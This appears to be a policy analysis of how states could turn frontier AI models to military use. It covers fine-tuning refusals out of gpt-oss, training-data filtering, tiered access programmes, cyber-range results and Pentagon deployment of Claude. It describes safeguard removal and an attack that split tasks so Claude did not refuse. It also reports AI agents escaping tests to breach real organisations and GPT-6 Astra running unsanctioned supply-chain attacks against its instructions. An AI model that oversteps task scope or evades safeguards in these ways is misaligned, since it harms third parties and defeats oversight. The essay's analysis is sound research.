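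Retraining easily cut gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests to nearly zero while preserving its general abilities. The released model had scored zero on one set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer, so its score greatly understated what it could do. The retrained model scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent.

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing the model's refusals and giving it a browser. The retrained model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even though the researchers had made training data specifically for that task. It beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On four other tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it averaged about the same as o3 and three to five points more than DeepSeek's model with a browser.

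In cybersecurity the extra training achieved very little. The released model had never refused in the cyber tests, so there was no hidden ability to uncover. The training raised its score on professional-level challenges slightly, by less than the margin of error. In five simulated computer networks, every model failed completely without hints. The failures came mostly from general weaknesses, as the model managed its time badly, mishandled its tools or gave up on approaches that were working. Several other attempts to raise its scores added no more than four percentage points.

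The same attacker, with the same budget, recovered a suppressed ability easily and mostly failed to create a missing one. Whether the model already has the ability matters more than the total amount of retraining. A state can recover an ability with little effort if the model learned it and was then trained to refuse, but training in an ability the model never learned can take substantial work.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained model didn't reach High in biology or cybersecurity. This was reassuring only because gpt-oss had limited abilities to uncover. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that by the start of September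 2026 OpenAI had put a much stronger closed model, Astra, in the "Critical" category for cybersecurity, a level above High. An attacker who removed the refusals from an open model of that strength would gain far more capability than one who did the same to gpt-oss.

The study may also understate what a patient attacker could add. Its training sets were fairly small, its tools were simple, and its cyber exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI was testing a product it hoped to release, and outsiders have little to compare the study with. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) identifies gpt-oss as the only frontier open-weight model whose developer is known to have reported such tests before release.

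### Knowledge the model never had

If suppressed knowledge comes back so easily, a developer might do better to keep it out of the model from the start. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss, cutting several biology-related sources in its training data by about half. To test whether the cut mattered, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose data hadn't had the same cut. When neither model refused, the two models did about equally well in biology, apparently because half the material was enough to learn from.

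O'Brien and colleagues filtered much more strictly. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, which is small by current standards. Before training, a program searched the documents for terms linked to biological threats. The strictest filter removed every document with two or more such terms, a little over 8 percent of the main collection. A less strict version sent some of the flagged documents to a small AI model, which put back the ones it judged harmless. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power used for training.

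The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder of two question formats about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities. The models then withstood up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times as many as with earlier methods. Harmless further training, the kind that undid circuit breaking, didn't restore the knowledge either. Teaching models false biology, which the team had expected to work better still, didn't help and often raised the filtered models' scores on the threat questions.

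Ten thousand steps is a lot compared with earlier defences, but it takes less than a day of computing. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone equipped to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be the greater obstacle. The data and tests they borrowed for their experiments had cost more than $200,000 to produce, even though the material was relatively harmless and made for research. They suggest that an attacker might need tens of thousands of dollars and a good deal of expert time.

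A state can easily afford such sums. The experts are harder to find, but a state that already employs people who can write and check this material has less need for a model that can supply it. This work is a real step, but how much of it an attacker would have to do is unknown because nobody has measured how much data is needed.

An attacker can also get around filtering by giving the model the missing information. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 1,000 questions about biological threats and gave the models a scientific abstract containing each answer. The filtered models now did well, because they could read the facts they had never learned. Circuit breaking made it harder for them to use the text, so the two defences worked better together. However, no model resisted an attacker who both retrained it and supplied the text.

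O'Brien and colleagues add that if a search engine can find the text, a person could find it too, so the model contributes little. This is fair for a single fact but less convincing for work that requires combining hundreds of papers, which a model can read much faster than a person. A state may also hold documents that no search engine can reach. Filtering therefore protects least against the states with the best archives, which are also the most likely to have a weapons programme.

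Filtering also works much better for some abilities than for others. O'Brien and colleagues think it works for precise facts that appear in a small share of documents. It hasn't worked well for general tendencies, such as producing abusive text or going along with harmful requests. Much of what armed forces want from a frontier model seems closer to the second group, because it draws on material found throughout the training data. A developer could hardly remove the knowledge needed to plan a supply route or find flaws in a program and still have a product that businesses would buy. The gpt-oss results fit this view, since the model failed at cybersecurity tasks mostly because it lacked general competence.

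The most likely gap in a civilian model is data that civilians don't have, such as Hickey's example of satellite and sensor readings of an adversary's missiles. The developer doesn't need to filter these readings out of a commercial model because it never had them. A military user would have to collect and label the data and train on it, and removing the model's refusals wouldn't make any of that work quicker.

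Evidence from 2026 on how well any of these defences hold is still thin. *TamperBench* (2026), which tests 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering, says earlier studies used such different attacks and measures that their results were hard to compare. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) calls built-in safeguards for open models promising but early-stage. O'Brien and colleagues tested filtering only on small models, mostly with multiple-choice questions, and acknowledge that better attacks might well recover more.

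### One model under two sets of safeguards

Every request to a closed model goes through the developer's computers, so the developer can decide separately for each customer what the model will do.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Anyone can buy access to Fable, but only people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted can get direct access to Mythos. Since the weights are the same, the difference must be in the software around them. Mythos keeps its safety training, and it refused malicious programming tasks about as often as other recent Claude models.

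Anthropic released the next pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, in November 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable's filters block requests for exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw), penetration testing (trial break-ins that a system's owner has authorised) and most biology research. An older Claude model answers these requests instead. An organisation that wants the blocked functions can apply to a verification programme for cybersecurity or one for the life sciences. If Anthropic approves, the organisation gets access to Mythos, with no retraining needed.

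Anthropic also changes what its safeguards block from one release to the next. In early testing, it recorded about 60 percent fewer cybersecurity blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1, and about 40 percent fewer in biology, though it says the safeguards are as robust as before. Since Fable 5.1, any user has been able to use the models to search source code for vulnerabilities.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme with two levels of approval, Blue and Red. OpenAI sets out the levels roughly as follows.

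| Model | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, with some exceptions | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

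In OpenAI's Codex app, the model refuses less only after an approved user turns on a switch that is off by default. Some safeguards stay in place even for Red customers. OpenAI's rules restrict everyone to systems that they own or have explicit permission to test, so an army that attacked a foreign network through Daybreak would break the rules unless OpenAI had agreed to change them. Governments have their own application form.

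The specialised cyber models get extra training as well as refusing less. OpenAI trained GPT-5.6-Cyber to find unknown flaws and combine exploits, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday*. But on one test of exploit writing, OpenAI found that the general model GPT-5.6 Sol, with fewer refusals, did better than GPT-5.6-Cyber under standard conditions. The successor, GPT-6 Cyber, seems to have gained more from its specialised training. OpenAI claims that it beats Astra on most cyber tasks even when Astra doesn't refuse, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*.

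This is additional training with obvious military value, so it comes closer to a weaponization step than removing a filter does. But OpenAI did it for companies that want to find and fix flaws in their own software. A government with access to the model would benefit from the training without doing any of it itself.

### Who still faces a barrier

A government that can persuade or compel a developer has almost no technical work to do at this stage. Persuasion has already partly worked in the United States. South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026) reports that before June 2026 only organisations such as the US government could use Anthropic's Mythos models. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that when Mythos 5 came out that month, Anthropic said it would lift some safeguards and deploy the model in collaboration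 with the government. The customers were to be a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and agreeing to help them is very different from agreeing to support an attack.

If a developer did agree, it might have a suitable model ready. Anthropic used a "helpful-only" variant of Mythos 5.1, one without safeguards, in some of its tests. If a developer refused, a government that tried to force it might spend months in court. That delay could matter a great deal, and a public dispute might alert rivals. Any delay would depend on the country's laws and politics, and a government that controls its companies more tightly might face none.

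Access rules can also determine who gets the knowledge a model lacks, making that gap a matter of permission rather than a technical limit. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could filter dangerous material out of the training data, then let trusted users connect the model to a database that contains it. Those users would regain most of what the filter had removed, while others would have only the filtered model.

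Foreign governments, even close allies, could not count on access to Mythos 5.1. In September 2026 Anthropic offered the model only to certain American organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, reported that the company had for the first time left the UK AI Security Institute out of testing before release. The institute did test the model behind Mythos 5.2 two months later.

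The US government can cut off access to AI models as well as allow it. Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*, an archive entry for an earlier system card, records that access to both models stopped on June 12, 2026 after a US export-control directive. Anthropic was selling their successors by September, but a foreign ministry or army that had built its work around Fable 5 would have suddenly lost access to it.

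A hostile state or a criminal group would have to pass as an approved customer, steal the weights, or find a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that the safeguards fail. Anthropic said at launch that it had found no jailbreak of critical severity for Fable 5.1. But *Beyond the Binary* notes that even heavily protected closed models remain open to jailbreaks. For GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI added stricter identity checks and closer monitoring of risky requests, so an impostor would also have to behave like a legitimate customer.

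Attackers can more easily use an open-weight model, which *TamperBench* puts only several months behind the closed frontier. Some security researchers complain, according to The Vanguard USA, that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open models with the guardrails removed. These researchers have an interest in looser rules, but their complaint is plausible because an attacker who can make do with a slightly older model avoids the approval process.

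Filtering would probably hinder small non-state groups most, because they lack the experts and private archives that a state could use to supply the missing knowledge. A well-filtered open model might keep a dangerous ability out of their reach for a long time. A state shut out of the best closed models is delayed in obtaining the capability, much as export controls can delay a country that wants centrifuges. Once the state has a model containing the knowledge it needs, the safeguards add very little further delay.

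## Cyber operations: from a capable model to a military effect

If any military use of AI lacks a weaponization step, it is probably cyber operations. A state that uses a model to design a missile still has to build the missile, whereas a cyber attack consists of commands, programs and messages, all of which a language model can write. Companies already market frontier models partly on their skill at finding software flaws.

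### The stages of an operation

An attacker begins by finding a weakness, such as a flaw in a program or an employee who will fall for a false message. A flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about is called a zero-day, because the maker has had zero days to fix it. The attacker uses the weakness to get into the network, often through an unimportant machine, and then moves through it, collecting passwords and permissions, until they control the machines they want. The last stage is the effect, which may be espionage, such as copying files, or sabotage, such as erasing files or stopping the equipment that the computers control.

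Military cyber operations go through the same early stages as those of spies and criminals, but they often have a different aim, such as making an air-defence network fail on a particular night. Most of the evidence about AI concerns finding weaknesses and moving through networks, so it bears more directly on spying than on causing a failure at a chosen time.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

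The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs the best-known public tests of whole operations. It uses cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model can attack without harming anyone. One of them, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a small company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimated that the attack would take human experts 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports the first complete solution of the range. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a forerunner of Anthropic's later Mythos models, finished it in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May AISI tested a later checkpoint (saved version) of the same model. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded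 in 3 of 10. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reported that GPT-5.5 had succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts in an earlier AISI test. Ten attempts are too few to read much into differences of this size.

A second range, Cooling Tower, simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. The April version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office computer systems, so its failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment. The May version solved the range in 3 of 10 attempts.

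*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, the study behind these two ranges, also found that each doubling of inference compute brought roughly the same additional progress. It compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, and the researchers did not see the gains stop. An attacker who could outspend AISI might therefore get further with the same model.

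Both ranges were easy in important ways. The models started with access to the network, so they skipped the entry stage. Nobody was defending the network, and a model was not penalized for setting off an alarm. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended systems once someone had given it access.

AISI then built a harder range called Zero Energy, with help from the security company SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the security design. The network follows many recommended practices, and its builders did not deliberately include a route through it. The models received a goal but no advice on how to reach it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both Astra models solved the range in every completed run.

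| Range | Model | Results reported | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones: small company, weak defences | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 6 of 10 |
| | GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower: industrial control system | Mythos Preview | April 2026 | None |
| | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | May 2026 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy: stronger defences, no planted route | GPT-5.6 Sol | December 2026 | None |
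| | GPT-6 Astra | December 2026 | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| | GPT-6.2 Astra | December 2026 | 12 of 12 |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026). AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the range, and its chief executive said that he and his colleagues had expected it to last much longer. Both Astra models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen any model do in its earlier ranges.

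Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines but still no security team to watch the alerts or respond to them. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards and, for technical reasons, one of the stronger protections in Windows. The models had no login details, but a configuration mistake let them reach internal systems without breaking in first, so they again skipped most of the entry stage.

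AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). This is a reasonable claim about the models' skill, because better tools, a bigger budget or a human guide could improve the results. It is weaker as a prediction about real networks, because the configuration mistake and the lack of defenders both made the test easier.

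According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, wrote that the results contain no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he noted that many live company networks may be less secure than the simulated one. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own.

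### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

AISI's ranges test how a model attacks a purpose-built network. OpenAI's rating of Astra relies more on flaws in real software. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on 1 September, making Astra the first model to receive it.

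A model can reach Critical by meeting either of two conditions. The first is finding zero-days of every severity in many well-protected, important real systems and writing working exploits for them, without human help. The second is devising and carrying out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target from start to finish, "given only a high level desired goal". The owner of a model that fully met the second condition would need to supply little more than the name of a target.

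Astra scored 100 percent on a benchmark for writing exploits. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious browser flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and also found and used two zero-days that weren't part of it. In sessions led by human experts, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and combined them into working attacks.

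The security company Irregular, working with OpenAI, tested Astra on current commercial software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular had grouped the challenges by predicted difficulty, but the predictions were not very accurate, since Astra solved 39 percent of the hard challenges and only 30 percent of the medium ones. Neither model solved any challenges in Elite, the group predicted to be hardest.

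Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI's definition of Critical refers to "hardened" targets. Irregular's conclusion and OpenAI's rating are consistent only if a target can count as hardened without being fully hardened, which makes the threshold somewhat lower than it sounds. AISI has since said that the Zero Energy results support OpenAI's rating.

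Another of Irregular's results matters more for military use. On a separate set of small tasks, Astra averaged 100 percent at finding and exploiting flaws, up from 85 percent for Sol. At evading detection, Astra scored 52 percent and Sol scored 51. These tests are too narrow to build a theory on, but evasion hardly improved, and it is the skill that a network without defenders tests least.

### Attacks on real organisations

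Anthropic's November 2025 report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes a group that used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and got into a small number of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. It estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign.

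The group used Claude rather than training its own model. It wrote a program that passed tasks to Claude, broke the operation into pieces that looked harmless, and pretended to be a security company testing its clients' defences. Most of its tools were ordinary ones that anybody could download. Claude also made mistakes, claiming to have found passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as secret. This account comes from Anthropic, which makes Claude. If it is roughly right, the conversion consisted of some programming and a cover story, but outside researchers complained that the account contained too little technical detail for them to check.

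By the summer of 2026 attackers could download the program as well. ARTEX, a free tool released in July for authorised security testing, turns a plain-language goal into commands for a team of AI agents. It has no model of its own and connects to outside ones, including Claude, GPT and DeepSeek. According to the FBI alert summarised in NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat*, criminals and spies had been using it in attacks since at least August, and some intrusions went from choosing a target to privileged access in under three hours. The developer withdrew it in October, but copies still circulate.

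CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, has responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools at federal agencies, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) adds that these tools let attackers work faster and against more targets at once, but haven't changed the techniques attackers use or the flaws they look for.

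Those attackers all intended to attack, but in July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share open models and data, without anyone telling them to. OpenAI later confirmed that the agents had escaped from one of its internal cybersecurity tests, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was not involved in the break-in. The company afterwards paused some of its frontier training for two weeks to tighten the isolation and monitoring of its training systems.

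These agents were general-purpose models that no one had built as weapons, yet they breached a real organisation. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model needs military conversion before it can attack a live network. The comparison is limited, though, because the agents had been told to write exploits in the test, so they already had an offensive task. OpenAI also believes that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. Those safeguards may stop ordinary customers from repeating it, but a developer, or a government working with one, can run the model without them.

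Similar accidents have happened elsewhere. Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without permission. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Anthropic's Mythos 5.

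AISI then measured how often a model would do this. It gave a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra a cybersecurity test and turned off the classifiers that detect and block cyber misuse. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model carried out a full supply-chain attack on software projects outside the scope of its task. A supply-chain attack puts malicious code into software that other people will install. GPT-5.6 Sol carried out such attacks in 6.3 percent of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

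These percentages measure behaviour, not success. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) explains that other language models simulated the whole environment, so no real reviewer had to believe Astra's fake identities and no real computer had to run its code. Astra may also have noticed that it was in a simulation. When AISI repeated the 10 scenarios that had most often led to attacks, with plainer instructions about what was out of bounds, full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, according to Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026). Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model yet, partly because it made no attempt to break out in tests modelled on the Hugging Face incident. GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 percent of those tests, so two reasonable evaluations ranked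 the two models in opposite orders.

A model like this will plainly attack without special training, but a military commander who has authorised an attack on one network does not want agents choosing a second one, perhaps in a neutral country. Keeping the agents within their orders may take a lot of work. AI companies need to do the same work for their civilian customers, though, so it wouldn't count as a weaponization step.

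### Why military cyber forces are hard to build

Researchers who study the daily work of cyber forces make the opposing case. In *No Shortcuts*, Max Smeets (2022) asks why so many states have set up military cyber commands but so few have used them to cause damage. He argues that a cyber force needs people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and an organisation that can coordinate them, so a state that has only bought some exploits has very little capability.

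Smeets thinks people matter most. Besides hackers, a force needs system administrators, testers, analysts who can make sense of a stolen document, linguists, lawyers, and planners who know what the operation is for. Its infrastructure includes the computers it attacks from, which mustn't be traceable to it, and the ranges where it trains and rehearses. The organisation has to settle, among other things, whether the army may destroy a system from which the state's own spies are still collecting information.

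*Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (Lindsay 2013) makes a related argument. Stuxnet was the program, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Zero-days were a small part of what its developers needed. They also had to learn exactly which equipment the plant used and how its engineers had arranged it, and to reach computers that weren't connected to the internet. They reportedly tested the program on centrifuges of the same type as Iran's. Press accounts date the start of the project to about 2006, and most of the damage came in late 2009 and early 2010.

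Iran lost only about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges to Stuxnet and soon made up the lost production. Lindsay concludes that serious cyber attacks on physical equipment favour states that are already strong, because only they can gather the necessary intelligence and do the testing. On this view, a capable model helps with writing exploits, but intelligence and testing still limit the operation.

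Both works came out before models could do any of this, so their lists need checking against newer evidence. AISI supports part of the argument. In a passage that Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, the institute says its test differs from a real attack because an attacker would still have to turn the model's ability into initial access and then avoid or outpace whoever was watching the network.

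### What the models take over, and what they leave

Models have helped most with obtaining exploits. During Irregular's tests, Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, in a common browser's code and on an up-to-date mobile device. A state that once had to employ rare specialists or pay a broker for exploits can now get some of them from a model, if it has access to one this capable. Tools have also become cheaper, since the Astra models made their own and ARTEX cost nothing.

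AI reduces the number of people needed for a cyber operation, but does not replace all of them. The FBI says that ARTEX lets attackers with little technical skill run complex operations against several targets at once. Attackers therefore need fewer of the programmers and operators on Smeets's list. A force may also need fewer analysts, linguists and lawyers, because a model can translate an intercepted email and explain what a piece of machinery does, but a government will presumably still want someone to be accountable for the choice of target.

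Infrastructure has changed less. By early November researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the public internet, so plenty of people can set up a system to attack from, but many do it carelessly. A criminal may accept the risk of discovery more easily than a military force that wants to stay hidden until a war begins. Rehearsal also takes a lot of work. AISI needed five months to build a convincing network for a fictional company. To copy a real network, a military force would first have to find out what was in it.

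There is little evidence that models solve the organisational problem. If anything, agents that can finish an intrusion in an afternoon give the army and the intelligence service less time to agree on it.

A state using AI also needs something that wasn't on Smeets's list, a model it can use without the developer watching. Anthropic noticed the 2025 campaign because it ran on Anthropic's own service. Open-weight models meet this need, but in AISI's internal tests in 2025 they trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months. AISI has since found a smaller gap, and Haigh now puts it at 4 to 6 months and expects open models with cyber abilities like Astra's during 2027. Many attackers already use less capable models. The FBI found that ARTEX users mostly choose Chinese models, above all DeepSeek's Flash family, which is capable and cheap and doesn't visibly resist requests that users describe as security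 testing.

Security companies do much of the remaining work, such as writing exploits, training staff and building cyber ranges, so a state could do most of it as civilian security work. Only the work on a particular foreign target, such as mapping an enemy's air-defence network and rehearsing against a copy, has little civilian purpose, so any weaponization step for cyber operations would have to be there.

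Defenders can use the same models. AISI reports that it used several of them to examine its own systems, and that every one found weaknesses worth fixing. If defenders move faster than attackers, fewer attacks will succeed, but that does not affect whether a weaponization step exists. A state whose attacks often fail may still not have needed to convert a civilian model for military use, just as a state with a finished bomb may face good air defences.

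### Spying, disruption and attacks on a schedule

For espionage, the weaponization step is close to nothing. ARTEX went from release as a testing tool to use in real attacks in about a month, including the time it took people to hear of it. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* reports that a Chinese espionage group, which the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda, used it against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and got into at least nine. A success rate of around 4 or 5 percent suits a spy who will take whatever turns up, but not one who needs the papers of a particular, well-guarded ministry. Getting those may still take months of work, and it is unknown how much of that work a model can do against alert defenders. But intelligence services did the same work before they had such models, so a state that already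 has such a service would have little to add before using one.

Disruption requires somewhat more preparation than espionage. An attacker with administrative control of an ordinary office network, which the Astra models achieved in Zero Energy, can usually erase its data or lock its owners out. A state that wanted to disrupt an enemy's economy, and didn't much mind which companies it hit, might therefore need only days or weeks more preparation than a spy. This estimate is less certain than the one for espionage, because in the ARTEX cases that iAfrica lists, the attackers stole data or tried to gain access, with no mention of shutting anything down. A state that wants to disable a particular railway or power company has to study that target first, which probably takes months.

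Wartime cyberattacks that must happen on a schedule are the hardest. On 24 February 2022, about an hour before Russian troops crossed into Ukraine, an attack disabled tens of thousands of modems that used the Viasat satellite network. Western governments blamed Russia. The attack was well timed, but it also cut off customers elsewhere in Europe and interfered with the remote monitoring of thousands of German wind turbines. A military planner needs to know in advance whether an attack will work, when it will take effect and what else it will disrupt. The public tests measure almost none of this. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy every time, but its median run took nearly three times as long as its fastest, which would be a problem for an attack timed to support an air strike.

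Cyber forces usually break into a target's network long before a war and then have to stay hidden. They can lose access at any time if the owner fixes the flaw or replaces the machine. That loss would matter less if a model could find a new way in within a day. To do so, the model would have to start outside a defended military network and repeat there what it has so far done in an undefended simulated one. AISI plans to test models starting from outside the network in the next version of Zero Energy.

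Causing physical damage adds the problem Lindsay described. Cooling Tower shows that a model can work through a simulated industrial system, but Stuxnet's developers also had to know how real centrifuges would behave when the program interfered with them. A model might shorten the programming from months to days without much shortening the spying and testing. For an important military target, the weaponization step seems likely to take several months even with the best current models, and it could still take years if the attack depends on a complicated physical process.

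A state can build many bombs from one design, but a cyber force has to repeat much of its preparation for each new target, and sometimes again after the target's owner changes the system. It can do this preparation in peacetime, so a state that has spent years inside a rival's power grid may have completed most of the weaponization step before a war starts. A rival that discovered the intrusion before then would have trouble telling it from ordinary spying.

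## Military planning and intelligence: the work of integration

Every military headquarters reads reports, writes plans, moves supplies and chooses targets, while few soldiers take part in cyber operations. A frontier model can help with all of this headquarters work without anyone building a new physical object. It can summarise intercepted messages, compare routes for a fuel convoy or suggest which building in a satellite photograph deserves a closer look. Before an army can use it this way, people have to connect it to military data, get it approved for classified networks, decide what staff may use it for, and teach them when to trust it. Hickey counts much of this integration work among his conversion costs.

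The best-known example is the Maven Smart System, which the data company Palantir runs for the US Department of Defense. Maven grew out of a 2017 project to sort drone footage. According to TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI*, a Polish account of BBC reporting, analysts use it to look through satellite images and drone video. Maven then passed data to Claude and other language models, which helped identify possible targets and prepare one-page reports for senior officers.

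### How commercial models reached military networks

A lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon has produced an unusually detailed account of how the company's models entered military service. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the undisputed facts in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

American intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024, after gaining access in November through Palantir, whose cloud system the government had already approved for secret data. The arrangement covered the Claude 3 and 3.5 models. The oldest had been on sale since March, so military access came at most eight months after civilian release.

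In March 2025 the Pentagon started using Claude Gov, a set of models that Anthropic made for national security customers. The commercial Claude has filters that can intervene when a request looks harmful. Claude Gov has only a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and they don't affect the model's behaviour. By January 2026 Claude Gov's terms of use allowed foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, which Anthropic forbids its ordinary customers.

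Security approval seems to have taken longer than changing the model. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support Top Secret projects. In June 2025 Claude received the highest cloud security approvals for unclassified work, and a month later the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million to integrate AI across the department. Each new Claude model must still go through security testing and evaluation by the cloud companies and the Pentagon before anyone can use it in operations. Eighteen months is long compared with the Iranian estimates, but the vetting may not have delayed first use much, because agencies reached Claude through companies that already had approved systems.

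With those arrangements in place, the military could adopt a newer model much faster. Anthropic announced Mythos on 7 April 2026 and offered it only to selected organisations. According to news reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, was deploying it around mid-April. That was about two months before Anthropic sold a model of that class to the public.

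GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that gives ordinary staff access to commercial models, opened in December 2025 with a government version of Google's Gemini for unclassified work. Classified networks were harder to enter. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Claude had until recently been the only model approved for classified settings, although several companies were selling strong models by then. On 1 May, seven companies signed agreements to put their models on classified networks, according to Martin (2026), in *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*. By September the Pentagon had begun deploying frontier models tuned for military work, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

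The public evidence on China concerns models that anyone can download. In November 2024 the journalists James Pomfret and Jessie Pang reported on a June 2024 paper by a team that included researchers at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science. The team had fine-tuned an early Llama model from Meta on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to make ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence and answering operational questions. Meta had released its early Llama models in February and July 2023. Its licence prohibited military use but could not prevent it once people had the weights. A research paper does not show deployment, and the reporting did not establish that any unit relied on ChatBIT.

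DeepSeek's models entered Chinese military projects faster, or at least the announcements came faster. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, under a licence with no ban on military use. In February the state arms maker Norinco presented the P60, a military support vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. Several Chinese army tenders that year also named the company. A tender shows that some office wants a product, and a manufacturer's announcement shows less, so these cases are better evidence of Chinese military interest in DeepSeek than of actual use.

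| Deployment | Time since civilian release | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 and 3.5 through Palantir, November 2024 | Up to 8 months | Host network, data connections, security approval |
| Claude Gov, March 2025 | 2 years after the first public Claude | The model, its safeguards, the terms of use |
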